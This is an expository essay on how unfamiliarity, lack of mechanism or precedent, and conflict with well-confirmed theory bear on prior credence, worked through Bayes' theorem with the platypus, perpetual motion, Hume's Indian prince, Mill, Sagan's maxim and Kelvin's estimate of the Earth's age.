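# Unfamiliarity and conflict with background knowledge as grounds for low credence

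## Credence, prior odds and the kinds of strangeness

People often reject a claim because it sounds strange. Philosophers and statisticians ask how much that strangeness should lower the probability a person assigns to the claim before looking at the evidence for it. The answer depends largely on why the claim seems strange. It may contradict a well-established theory, lack a known mechanism, lack a precedent, or only be new to the person who hears it. The question comes up in physics, zoology and medicine, and in the argument over superhuman AI (AI systems that outperform the best humans across most intellectual work). Some people fear that such AI will lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, while others find these outcomes too far-fetched to take seriously.

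Someone who never studied science might find two claims about equally odd. The first is that an inventor has built a machine that does useful work forever without any supply of energy. The second is that some animal lays eggs and feeds its young on milk.

The platypus and the echidna are such animals, and European zoologists were slow to accept that they lay eggs. According to *Discovered*, a University of Cambridge article about specimens found in the university's zoology museum, naturalists looked for proof for 85 years, and scientists at home ignored or dismissed the results the naturalists sent back. In 1884 William Caldwell and a large group of Aboriginal Australians settled the matter when they found an echidna with an egg in her pouch and a platypus that had laid one egg and was about to lay another.

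Nobody has produced a perpetual motion machine, though people have tried to patent one. The patent-law chapter *Inoperability* describes *Newman v. Quigg*, in which the inventor claimed an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) called it a perpetual motion machine and rejected the claims. When the National Bureau of Standards tested the device, its efficiency was at most 77 percent, so it put out less energy than it took in. The courts upheld the rejection. Under *Models, Exhibits, Specimens* (2012), a section of the USPTO's manual, examiners do not ordinarily ask for a working model to show that a device operates, but they make an exception for perpetual motion.

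That exception seems reasonable, but a zoological journal's standing rule against egg-laying mammals would seem much less so. The machine would break the law of conservation of energy, which engineers and physicists test, intentionally or not, each time they measure what goes into an engine or a battery and what comes out. If the machine worked, a great many of those measurements would need a new explanation. Accepting the animal requires far less revision. Lizards lay eggs, cows give milk, and no law of physics or chemistry prevents one body from doing both. Zoologists had assumed until the 1790s that all mammals bear live young, but they had based that generalisation on the mammals they happened to know, and a continent whose animals they had barely seen was a likely place for it to fail.

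*Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018) recounts that in 1758 the moral philosopher asked his readers to imagine a die with a million faces. In conversation people call it impossible to throw one particular face, but given enough throws it will come up. A face that the die does not have will never come up, and that is physical impossibility. Somebody who has watched only a few throws has probably seen neither, and cannot tell which kind of impossibility they are dealing with unless they know something about the die. A person who knows no physics and no zoology is in the same position with the machine and the animal, neither of which has come up.

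### Odds and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Background knowledge is everything a person already accepts when assessing a claim, including theories, observations and known frequencies. The prior is the credence the claim deserves given this background knowledge, before anyone considers the particular evidence under discussion. In *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, the philosopher John Earman (1993) writes K for background knowledge and Pr(A|K) for the prior of a claim A, where the bar means "given".

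New evidence moves the credence. How far it does so depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule for combining the prior with the likelihood ratio is Bayes' theorem, which bears the name of Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century clergyman whose essay on the subject Price edited after his death. For a claim H and evidence E the theorem runs:

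P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

The same equation holds for the negation of H. Dividing the one by the other removes P(E), which is often the hardest term to estimate, and leaves

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so this is simply

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, illustrates the rule with a medical test. There is one sick patient for every four healthy ones, so the prior odds that a given patient is sick are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7 or about 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Out of 100 patients, 20 are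 sick and 80 are healthy, and 18 of the sick and 24 of the healthy test positive, which is a ratio of 3 to 4. If the disease were rare, with one sick person for every 10,000 healthy ones, the same positive result would give odds of only 3 to 10,000, because the likelihood ratio would still be 3 but the prior odds would be much lower.

Strangeness matters if it justifies a low prior, because evidence that would settle an ordinary question will then leave the claim improbable. The patent office is therefore right to want a working model. The odds form also helps to locate a disagreement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out, people with different priors can often agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data, and then their dispute about what the data show comes from their different priors.

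Sometimes, though, the problem is a weak likelihood ratio. In 1799 George Shaw, keeper of the natural history collections at the British Museum, published a description of a platypus skin and admitted to "some doubts as to the genuine nature of the animal". Birney's *12th genome of Christmas* quotes the passage and explains that hoaxes were rife at the time, with traders stitching together parts of different animals to fool European visitors. Shaw's doubt therefore need not have rested on the oddity of a furry animal with a duck's bill. Because forgeries were common, such a skin might well have reached London even if no such animal lived, so its arrival was only moderate evidence. Shaw did accept the platypus as real, as the Natural History Museum's *The platypus puzzle* records. Decades later, Caldwell's eggs were much stronger evidence on the separate question of how the animal reproduces,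 because it is hard to think of any way, innocent or fraudulent, to obtain a platypus in the middle of laying if platypuses do not lay eggs.

A prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Earman argues that even a well-confirmed law does not justify a prior of zero for an event that would violate it. Physicists spend many hours and a good deal of money looking for proton decay, which nobody has ever observed, and he thinks this would be hard to understand if the probability of decay were zero. So conflict with a law can push a prior very low, but there should be some evidence that would bring it back up.

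### Given what?

In speech, it is easy to drop the upright bar in Earman's notation and call a claim improbable without saying what it is improbable in relation to. The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *The Meaning of Probability*, objected that this makes no more sense than calling a town distant without having in mind a place it is distant from. "No proposition is in itself either probable or improbable", he wrote; it is probable or improbable in relation to a body of knowledge. The philosopher C. D. Broad (1922), reviewing Keynes, concluded that a claim can be highly probable on certain data and turn out false without the judgement of probability having been mistaken. He also concluded that one claim can have many probabilities at once, high on some data and low on others.

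How strange something is also depends on a person's experience. In another of Price's thought experiments, which Stigler also describes, a person arrives in the world with no experience. The newcomer notices the sun, sees it set, and has no idea whether it will return. After a single return, Price allows odds of 3 to 1 that the chance of another is better than even. A sunrise is about as strange as anything could be to the newcomer, though everyone else treats it as the standard example of something one can count on.

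An egg-laying platypus was improbable given what a London zoologist accepted in 1800, but not for anyone who had opened a nest and seen the eggs. Some of the resistance may have come from a wish rather than from knowledge. According to the University of Cambridge, Jack Ashby of the Cambridge museum thinks many conservative scientists did not want an egg-laying mammal to exist because it would support the theory of evolution. Such a wish can make a claim feel strange, but it is not background knowledge and should not affect the prior.

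The same goes for the person who finds the machine and the animal equally odd. If they know no physics, nothing they accept counts against the machine in particular, and they have not reasoned badly. They lack information, some of which they can easily get by asking an engineer. Once they learn that engineers regard such machines as hopeless and that zoologists have no comparable objection to the animal, their background knowledge changes, and they should have less credence in the machine than in the animal, even if they never learn the engineers' reasons.

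Keynes held that once the facts are given, what is probable in the light of them is "independent of our opinion", so on his view the prior is not a matter of taste. Bayesians disagree about this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the rules of probability alone do not even determine whether a hundred black ravens should raise or lower one's credence that the next raven will be black, because that depends on the prior. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, meaning roughly that the person's credences fit together as probabilities must. Objective Bayesians require more than coherence, typically that people spread their credence evenly over certain possibilities unless they have a reason not to.

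If we define the prior as the credence that a claim *deserves*, we take a side in this dispute, but we assume only that people can misjudge what their own background knowledge supports. Without that assumption there would be little to discuss, because someone who gave the platypus one chance in a billion because it sounded silly would have made no mistake, as long as their other credences were consistent with that one.

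### Four grounds

A person who calls a claim strange might mean that it conflicts with a theory, that it lacks an explanation, that it doesn't fit the record of past events, or only that they haven't come across anything like it.

A claim conflicts with a well-confirmed theory when the theory implies that the claim is false or extremely improbable. The machine conflicts with the conservation of energy in this way. When accepted theory makes a claim neither probable nor improbable, the case is one of silence. David Hume and John Stuart Mill drew a similar distinction between what is contrary to experience and what is merely unlike it.

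A claim lacks a mechanism when nobody can say what process would produce the claimed thing. It lacks precedent when nobody has observed an event of that kind. It is unfamiliar to the person judging it when it is unlike what they have met before, whatever theory implies about it.

In *The Environment and Disease*, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) listed nine viewpoints for judging whether something in people's surroundings causes a disease or is merely associated with it. Several match the grounds above. Under "plausibility", he asked whether biologists know of a mechanism, but said that one cannot demand this because it depends on the biology of the day. Under "coherence", he asked that the causal claim not seriously conflict with the known facts about the disease. Under "analogy", he appealed to precedent, noting that doctors who had seen the effects of thalidomide and rubella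 in pregnancy would accept slighter evidence against a similar drug or virus. He also warned against dismissing a new association light-heartedly as "just too odd".

Hill illustrated how that goes wrong with a nineteenth-century prize essayist who wanted to show how ridiculous some supposed causes were. The essayist compared believing in them to catching typhus on an emigrant ship and blaming the vermin on the bodies of the sick. But body lice do carry typhus. The essayist had no theory that ruled this out, and he thought it absurd only because he didn't know of a mechanism.

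This slip is easy to make because the two grounds resemble each other. Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, calls the difference between plausibility and coherence subtle and explains it with two questions. For plausibility, one asks whether one could imagine a mechanism that would have produced the results. For coherence, one assumes that the established theory is correct and asks whether the results would fit into it. The typhus claim did badly on plausibility in the essayist's day, but there is no sign in Hill's account that it did badly on coherence.

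These grounds tend to occur together, though not every case has all of them. The perpetual motion machine conflicts with theory and has no workable mechanism or precedent, but it is familiar, since inventors have proposed such machines so often that the patent office has a rule about them. The egg-laying mammal was unfamiliar in London, had no precedent that zoologists there accepted, and conflicted with a generalisation about mammals, but the mechanism of egg-laying was already fairly well understood from hens.

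Confusing the different grounds for low credence can make a person's credence too low or too high. If nothing of a certain kind has ever happened, nobody has had a case to study, so probably nobody can explain how it would happen, and most people will find it outlandish. Someone who lowers their credence once for the missing precedent, again for the missing mechanism and a third time for the outlandishness may have counted one fact three times. Multiplying the odds by several factors is legitimate only if each factor takes account of those already counted. The opposite error is to become more hopeful about a perpetual motion machine because zoologists once scoffed at the platypus. The zoologists put too much weight on a generalisation from the animals they knew, and correcting that mistake does not make a claim that conflicts with the conservation of energy any more likely.

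## Contrary to experience or merely unlike it: Hume, Campbell and Mill

Philosophers first argued about the difference between reports that conflict with experience and reports that merely fall outside it over a story about ice in John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). In the story, a Dutch ambassador told the King of Siam that water in northern countries sometimes grew so hard that an elephant could walk on it. The king had believed the ambassador's other strange stories because he took him for an honest man, but to this one he answered, "now I am sure you lie". *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability* (Vanderburgh, 2005) explains Locke's point, which was that a report's credibility depends partly on how well it fits the hearer's other experience. A report that somebody walked across a pond in December is easier for an Englishman to believe than for a person from the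 tropics.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume took up the story in "Of Miracles", a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that argues against believing in miracles on the strength of testimony. The story is awkward for him because if uniform experience outweighs the word of people who say they saw a dead man rise, it also seems to outweigh the word of people who say they saw a river freeze. Hume ignored the problem in the first edition. Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), recounts that Hume added a paragraph about an Indian prince to the 1750 edition, and then a further note that reached the printer too late to go in its proper place.

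Hume held that the prince "reasoned justly" when he refused to believe the first reports of frost, and that only very strong testimony should have changed his mind. But he also held that the reports were not contrary to the prince's experience, only "not conformable" to it, meaning that they described something unlike anything he had met.

Hume drew a related distinction between marvels, which are merely extraordinary, and miracles, which violate a law of nature. The sudden death of a seemingly healthy man is not a miracle, because people have often seen this happen. A dead man coming back to life would be a miracle, because nobody has observed that "in any age or country". Broad (1917) gave the example of a lion entering his room through the keyhole, which would be a miracle, whereas a lion entering by the door would only be a marvel.

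Hume's defence of the prince runs roughly as follows:

1. Observations made in certain circumstances are evidence of what happens in those circumstances.
2. The prince has only ever observed water in a hot climate.
3. His observations are therefore evidence that water stays liquid in hot climates, and they leave open what it does in cold ones.
4. The travellers' report is about a cold climate, such as Muscovy in winter.
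5. So the report contradicts nothing that his observations support, however many he has made.

Bayes' theorem supports this. One hypothesis is that water hardens in severe cold, and its rival is that water stays liquid at every temperature. Both predict that the prince will see liquid rivers every day of his life, so the likelihood ratio of those observations is 1. If he gave freezing odds of 1 to 50 relative to its rival as a boy, the rivers give him no reason to change those odds as an old man. Resurrection is different, because people have watched over the dead in every climate. Each burial after which nothing happens is slight evidence against the hypothesis that the dead sometimes return.

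This does not settle what odds the prince should start with. Hume thought analogy would give the prince little help, because water hardens all at once rather than thickening gradually as it cools. Earman disagrees, since the prince must have seen vapour condense and molten metal set. Those changes suggest that cooling can turn one state of matter into another, so freezing deserves at least some credence. Langtry, in *Hume on Testimony to the Miraculous* (1972), adds that the prince could learn from a theory that water solidifies below a certain temperature, even if he had never seen ice or heard a reliable report of it. Hume wrote as if the only evidence for a generalisation were observed instances of it.

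### Critics and defenders

George Campbell, a Scottish minister, rejected Hume's distinction in *A Dissertation on Miracles* (1762). He argued that, to the prince, water becoming as hard as pavement is as unlikely as a lifeless body living again. The prince could say of ice what Hume said of resurrection, that nobody had ever observed it as far as he could learn. According to *The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors* (1998), Hume's early critics objected that miracles are no more contrary to our experience than ice was to the prince's.

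Campbell is right that the prince would find the two stories equally outlandish, but this shows only that they are equally unfamiliar to him. He has seen dead bodies in ordinary conditions, but he has never seen water in a hard frost. His observations therefore bear much more on the story about the dead than on the one about ice.

Earman also objects that Hume's late note shifts from the prince's experience to that of all mankind. Muscovites have seen ice, so ice does not contradict human experience as a whole. But the prince can learn what Muscovites have seen only through testimony, which is what he is trying to assess. Besides, if humans arose in the hot climate of Africa, there was a time when nobody had seen ice. By the rule Earman attributes to Hume, a report of ice would then have deserved no credence.

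Hume also says in his note that a miracle must be contrary to experience in cases "where all the circumstances are the same". Earman replies that circumstances are never exactly the same, and that people must investigate to find out which ones matter. All induction extends conclusions from an observed range to an unobserved one. If the prince may not extend his conclusion from hot places to cold ones, it is hard to see why anyone may extend a conclusion from last year to next year.

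This is a good objection to any rule that only counts instances. It is weaker against the Bayesian version, where the prince's other knowledge determines how far he should generalise. He has seen heat and cold change wax, metal and vapour, so he has a reason to think temperature might matter to water, but no such reason to think the date does. Whether a report conflicts with his experience or merely goes beyond it therefore depends on what he knows about the relevant circumstances as well as on what he has observed.

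Earman mainly objects that Hume gives a probability of 1 to any law supported by sufficiently long and uniform experience. A miracle would then have a prior of zero, which no testimony could raise. If Hume instead gives the law a probability slightly below 1, a miracle differs from a marvel only in degree.

Hume's defenders deny that he held the extreme view. Vanderburgh points out that when Hume speaks of a "proof" from experience, he means the highest assurance anyone can have about a matter of fact, which still falls short of certainty. Peter Millican cites a letter of 1761 in which Hume wrote that a weaker proof gives way to a stronger one. The defenders agree less about the distinction between what is contrary to experience and what is merely unlike it. Vanderburgh thinks Hume was entitled to define miracles narrowly, because only a violation of a law could be a special kind of evidence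 for a religion. Millican, in *Earman on Hume on Miracles* (2013), thinks the distinction in the note about the prince plays no significant role, and that Hume treated a miracle as just an extreme case of an improbable event. Millican thereby clears Hume of dogmatism but concedes that the difference is one of degree.

Millican's *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (2025) criticises Hume for treating the two alike. A Christian agrees that the dead normally stay dead, since otherwise the resurrection of Jesus would not be exceptional. But she claims that God intervened, which would change the situation much as a Russian winter changes the prince's. If so, observations of ordinary burials are no better evidence about the resurrection than observations of Indian rivers are about ice in Russia. Millican thinks people can still reasonably reject reports of miracles, on the grounds that there is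 no good evidence of supernatural intervention in general.

Anyone can escape a conflict this way, by adding a new circumstance. An inventor could say that energy is conserved everywhere except inside his machine, and no measurement made outside it would contradict him. But we also have to ask how probable the added circumstance is. The prince can climb a hill and find that some places are colder than others, and he has seen what cooling does to metal. The inventor has no comparable evidence, so his claim remains about as improbable as before.

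### Mill's scale

John Stuart Mill kept Hume's distinction but divided it more finely. In *Of The Grounds Of Disbelief*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*, he observed that the evidence for a strange report always rests on a generalisation with exceptions, such as that whatever a hundred witnesses affirm is true. How far to doubt the report depends on the kind of generalisation it would contradict.

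For Mill, the strongest generalizations are the laws of number and extension and the law that every event has a cause. He regarded exceptions to these as permanently incredible. Particular laws of causation come next, which people have tested so often that they can rule out errors of observation. If somebody reports that a cause was present but its usual effect did not follow, Mill would first ask whether something might have counteracted it, as a net might stop a falling stone. People usually have some idea how common such counteracting causes are, and can judge the report accordingly. If the witness insists that nothing counteracted the cause, Mill would disbelieve the report unless the evidence was strong enough to overturn the law.

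The weakest generalisations are what Mill called uniformities of coexistence, in which people have always found certain properties together in a kind of thing but have not shown that they are causally connected. Travellers' tales mostly conflict with generalisations of this sort, and Mill's examples include men with tails, flying fish and the King of Siam's ice. These generalisations vary greatly in strength. One about the structure of all living bodies covers so many varied observations that it comes close to a law of causation. Flying fish and the platypus broke only narrow generalisations, so Mill did not think the reports of them very improbable.

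He went further about reports of a new kind of thing, which he called "not in the slightest degree incredible". The hearer should reject such a report only if the witness is more likely to be lying or mistaken than the thing is to have escaped notice until now. Much therefore depends on where the witness has been. An unknown large mammal could have escaped notice more easily in the Australia of 1799 than in Kent, where it would have had to hide from millions of people.

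Mill said these unheard-of but possible facts were the ones Hume had called not conformable to experience. He reports that Jeremy Bentham, in a treatise on evidence, called them "disconformable in specie" (in kind) and distinguished them from facts disconformable "in toto" (altogether) or "in degree".

Mill advised suspending judgement in such cases and waiting for confirmation from unconnected sources, provided the testimony shows no sign of zeal, vanity or a love of marvels. He thought the King of Siam should have done this. Hume was more lenient towards his prince, but the two views are compatible if we put them in terms of credence, since suspending judgement need not mean a credence of one half. The king's mistake was to be sure that the ambassador was lying. He could have given the ice one chance in twenty and still have questioned the crew of the next Dutch ship.

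Mill was probably too confident that further inquiry would soon settle such questions. He wrote that it "will not fail to confirm the assertion if it be true", but it took 85 years to prove that the platypus lays eggs. A few years without confirmation may be only weak evidence against a claim, especially if what it describes is hard to observe.

Earman also objects to the upper part of the scale. Mill says people should totally disbelieve a claim that contradicts a complete induction, and that only a better established law can overturn a law. Langtry's discussion of astronomy suggests that this is too strict. Astronomers may abandon a theory because of a single observation that nobody repeats for decades, or that nobody could repeat, such as the collapse of the only star of its type. But the order of Mill's scale still holds if very low credence replaces total disbelief.

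### What makes a claim extraordinary

The best-known modern version of this idea is the astronomer Carl Sagan's maxim that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Sagan popularised it in 1979, according to Deming (2016) in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, and repeated it in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*, according to an essay on pseudo-scepticism of the same title. The essay adds that he borrowed it from the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, whose wording was "An extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof" (wiki article, *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*). The wiki article also credits the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace with saying that the weight of the evidence must be proportioned to the strangeness of the claim, though this may be a later writer's paraphrase.

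The idea that extraordinary events need stronger evidence is older than Hume, Campbell and Mill. Earman quotes Peter Annet, who in the 1740s attacked the story of the resurrection and wrote that "a history of an extraordinary uncommon kind should have more than common proof". Earman considers this a platitude, because Hume's opponents also knew that miracles need very strong evidence and thought they had it in some cases.

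Deming complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and that people have used the maxim to discredit research on anomalies and even well-supported mainstream hypotheses. He proposes a strict definition, which he traces to Hume, that counts a claim as extraordinary only if a massive amount of existing evidence directly contradicts it. Claims that are merely novel, or that go against a human consensus, do not qualify. By extraordinary evidence he means an extraordinarily large amount of ordinary evidence.

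Hume used "extraordinary" more broadly than Deming, whose definition fits what Hume called a miracle. In the note about the prince, Hume says that freezing "may be denominated extraordinary" and needs "pretty strong testimony" to convince people in a warm climate, but he denies that it is contrary to uniform experience. He asked for stronger testimony the more unusual an event was.

A claim can also have a very low prior when nothing contradicts it. In Millican's example, a man called Fred takes a test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, whether or not the person has the condition. If Fred tests positive, the probability that he has it is only 1 in 1,002. No law rules out Fred's having the condition, and if he were the one person in a million who has it, we would still expect the other 999,999 not to have it. McMahon,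 in a chapter also called *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, accordingly defends Sagan's demand both for claims that are contrary to well-substantiated science and for claims that people know to be highly improbable. A claim can also have a low prior for other reasons, such as the amount of detail it contains.

The example also counts against Deming's view of extraordinary evidence. Each positive result multiplies Fred's odds by 999. If the errors of repeated tests are independent, a second positive result brings the odds to almost exactly even, and a third brings them to nearly 1,000 to 1 in favour. Three observations are enough because all three tests going wrong would be extremely unlikely. Millican's revision of Hume's rule for testimony similarly implies that a report makes an initially improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of that event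 is even less probable than the event itself.

Sagan's maxim then follows from Bayes' theorem, since the lower the prior odds, the higher the likelihood ratio has to be. But it provides no way to identify which claims have low prior odds. Deming is right that novelty alone does not show that a claim has low prior odds, and that demanding extraordinary evidence for a claim just because it is new misuses the maxim. He goes too far in setting consensus aside as well, since the agreement of engineers about perpetual motion is evidence even for someone who knows no physics.

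## Conflict with a well-confirmed theory

A claim that contradicts a well-confirmed theory usually deserves a low prior. How low depends on how sure we are of the theory, and on how likely the claim would be if the theory were wrong. The law of total probability combines the two. For a claim H and a theory T it runs:

P(H) = P(H|T) × P(T) + P(H|not-T) × P(not-T)

If T rules H out, P(H|T) is zero and the first product vanishes, leaving

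P(H) = P(H|not-T) × P(not-T)

If a theory T excludes a hypothesis H, P(H) cannot exceed the credence that T is false, because P(H|not-T) cannot exceed 1. Someone who is 99% sure of T cannot consistently give H a credence of 2%. Mill made the same point without numbers in *Of The Grounds Of Disbelief*.

The effect varies greatly in size, as three made-up cases show. The last column gives the likelihood ratio needed to bring H to even odds.

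| Case | P(T) | P(H given T) | P(H given not-T) | P(H) | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with a very secure theory | 0.999999 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00000001 | about 100 million |
| Conflict with a fairly secure theory | 0.95 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.015 | about 66 |
| Silence | any value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 |

A claim that conflicts with the very secure theory has a one in a hundred million chance of being true. A claim that conflicts with the fairly secure one has a 1.5% chance, which is 1.5 million times higher, though people might say that both "contradict accepted science". If T implies nothing about a claim, confirming T doesn't change the claim's probability. Conservation of energy implies nothing about whether a furry animal can lay eggs, so no number of experiments on engines could have given zoologists evidence about whether the platypus does.

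If a theory T rules out a hypothesis H, anyone who becomes convinced of H has to give up T. This is one reason physicists were so cautious in 2011, when neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light.

### What a successor theory keeps

A claim H that conflicts with a basic theory T is often improbable even if T is false. In such cases, P(H|not-T) and the chance that T is false are both small, and both lower the probability of H. P(H|not-T) is often small because a theory becomes well confirmed by making many correct predictions, and any theory that replaces it has to make nearly the same predictions wherever people have checked them.

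Einstein's relativity replaced Newtonian mechanics, but the two theories nearly agree at low speeds. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, about 30 kilometres per second, relativity changes the Newtonian figure for a body's kinetic energy by less than one part in a hundred million. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, it more than triples the figure. Suppose somebody in 1900 had claimed that a cannonball rose to twice the height its launch speed allowed. The claim would have conflicted with Newtonian mechanics. Physicists were about to replace that theory, but this would not have helped the claim, because relativity rules it out just as firmly.

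In Newton's physics, time is the same for everybody, so two perfect clocks that part and meet again must agree. Relativity implies that they will usually disagree, though the difference is less than a millionth of a second for clocks that travel around the world by airliner. No clock in 1900 could have shown such a small difference, so a successor theory could predict it without contradicting the observations that supported Newton.

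So a conflict with the theory is a strong reason to doubt a claim within the range where people have tested the theory, and a much weaker reason outside it. Physicists call the range in which a theory works its domain of validity, which can have limits of speed, size, temperature, duration or precision.

If T means that Newtonian mechanics is literally true, P(T) is practically zero, because the theory is false, and the upper limit on P(H) is useless. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, instead ask whether a theory is adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features of a system as precisely as the problem requires. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes but not for calculating the orbitals of electrons. If T means "this theory is adequate here", P(T) can be close to one for a problem about a bridge and close to zero for a problem about an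 atom.

### Theory, model and calculation

People who say that a theory rules something out are relying on an argument, which can be flawed even if the theory is true. Ord and colleagues examined this problem in reports that give some catastrophe a tiny probability. Suppose a report puts the probability at one in a billion, which is the probability if its argument is sound. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Likewise, a report that calls the catastrophe impossible shows only that it is impossible if the report's argument is sound.

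For an argument of this kind to be sound, the theory must be adequate, the model must be adequate and the calculations must be correct. The model is the simplified description of the particular system to which somebody applies the theory. If calculation errors are independent of the rest, then

P(argument is sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

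If a theory has a credence of 0.999999, a model 0.99 and a calculation 0.999, the product is about 0.989, which leaves a doubt of about 1.1%. Almost all of this doubt comes from the model and the calculation, so further confirmation of the theory would hardly reduce it.

These values for the model and the calculation are not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, though Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the hard sciences may be less prone to error.

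It is harder to say how probable H is if the argument fails. The thousandfold increase depends on an assumed chance of one in a thousand. If that chance were one in a million, the overall probability would only double, to about two in a billion. An example from the same paper illustrates this. In 1999 physicists estimated a risk below two in a billion per year that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, would produce a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth. Their argument relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural bombardment by cosmic rays. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this argument was flawed, because observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they arrived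 at an even lower limit, of less than one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion still seems to have been right.

An alleged conflict with a theory can fail to discredit a claim because the theory is false, because the claim lies outside the range where people have tested the theory, or because the conflict depends on an extra assumption. Biologists counted 48 human chromosomes for more than 30 years, so a correct report of 46 would have conflicted with a false count that everybody accepted. An extra assumption misled the designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test of 1954. They understood the nuclear theory, but they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Before the test, a prediction of 15 megatons would have seemed to contradict nuclear physics, although it contradicted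 only the model.

### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued for decades that geologists were contradicting physics. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), he accused some of them of overlooking "essential principles of Thermo-dynamics". In *On Geological Dynamics* (1869), he wrote that much of British popular geology was in "direct opposition to the principles of Natural Philosophy".

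Some of Thomson's criticism of the geologists was justified. Charles Lyell had suggested that chemical reactions heat the Earth's interior, and that the heat drives electric currents which separate the substances so that they can react again, in an endless cycle. In his 1862 paper, Thomson rightly compared this to a self-winding clock that goes for ever, since Lyell's cycle would in effect be a perpetual motion machine. Thomson also argued, in *The "Doctrine of Uniformity" in Geology Briefly Refuted* (1865), that the Earth could not have been losing heat at anything like its present rate for 20 billion years, which is more than four times the age that geologists now accept.

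But Kelvin also worked out a date. Miners and well-diggers find that the ground gets hotter as they go down, so heat must be flowing out. Kelvin assumed that the Earth began as a uniformly hot body and that its surface then cooled quickly. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) compares this to moving a roast turkey from the oven to a freezer. After 5 minutes only the outer centimetre has cooled, and it takes 20 minutes for the cold to reach 2 centimetres. As the cold layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply from the surface inwards, so the steepness reveals how long the body has been cooling. In Kelvin's solution

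G = V / √(πκt), and therefore t = V² / (πκG²)

where G is the rise in temperature per foot of depth near the surface, V is the difference between the original temperature and that of the surface, κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock, and t is the time since cooling began. Kelvin took V as 7,000 degrees Fahrenheit, κ as 400 square feet per year and G as one degree per 50 feet. This gives 98 million years. He admitted that scientists knew very little about how rock behaves at high temperatures, and so allowed anything from 20 to 400 million years.

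Kelvin's arithmetic was correct, and better measurements would still have left his estimate of the Earth's age far too low. According to American Scientist, his calculation gives between 24 and 96 million years even with modern values, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. If it had cooled for that long in the way Kelvin supposed, the temperature underground would rise with depth only about a seventh as fast as it does.

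Kelvin relied on the conservation of energy, but he also had to assume that the Earth was rigid, that its physical properties were the same throughout, and that there was no undiscovered source of energy. John Perry, an engineer who had once been his assistant, saw in 1894 that the problem was in these assumptions. He tried to persuade Kelvin privately, then published his criticism in *Nature* in 1895. If the hot interior can flow, even very slowly, it keeps bringing heat up to the base of a thin solid crust, and the temperature gradient near the surface stays steep for much longer. Perry found that with a solid crust 50 kilometres thick over a freely circulating fluid, the measurements were compatible with an age of 2 or 3 billion years.

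Kelvin had some evidence for rigidity. The tides in the solid Earth showed that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres of the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust, are as stiff as steel. This evidence was sound, but tides rise and fall within hours, and Kelvin was applying it to how rock behaves over a billion years. Perry reminded him of cobbler's wax. Kelvin liked to demonstrate its properties by putting a layer of it on water, with corks underneath and bullets on top. For days nothing seemed to happen, but within a year the corks had risen through the wax and the bullets had sunk to the bottom. Perry granted that rock is not like wax, "but 10⁹ years is a long time, and the forces are great!"

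Kelvin's published reply, which appears in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, did not deal with this. Most of it concerns another of Perry's suggestions, that rock conducts heat better when hot. Kelvin cited laboratory results for five kinds of rock. As temperature rose, conductivity hardly changed in basalt and marble and fell in the other three. This was a fair objection to that suggestion, but not to the other ways heat might move more easily at depth. Perry had meanwhile sent *Nature* a more general solution, in *On the Age of the Earth* (1895), for a cooling sphere whose properties vary with temperature. Kelvin ended by lowering his estimate to about 24 million years, because new experiments suggested that rock melts at a much lower temperature than he had assumed.

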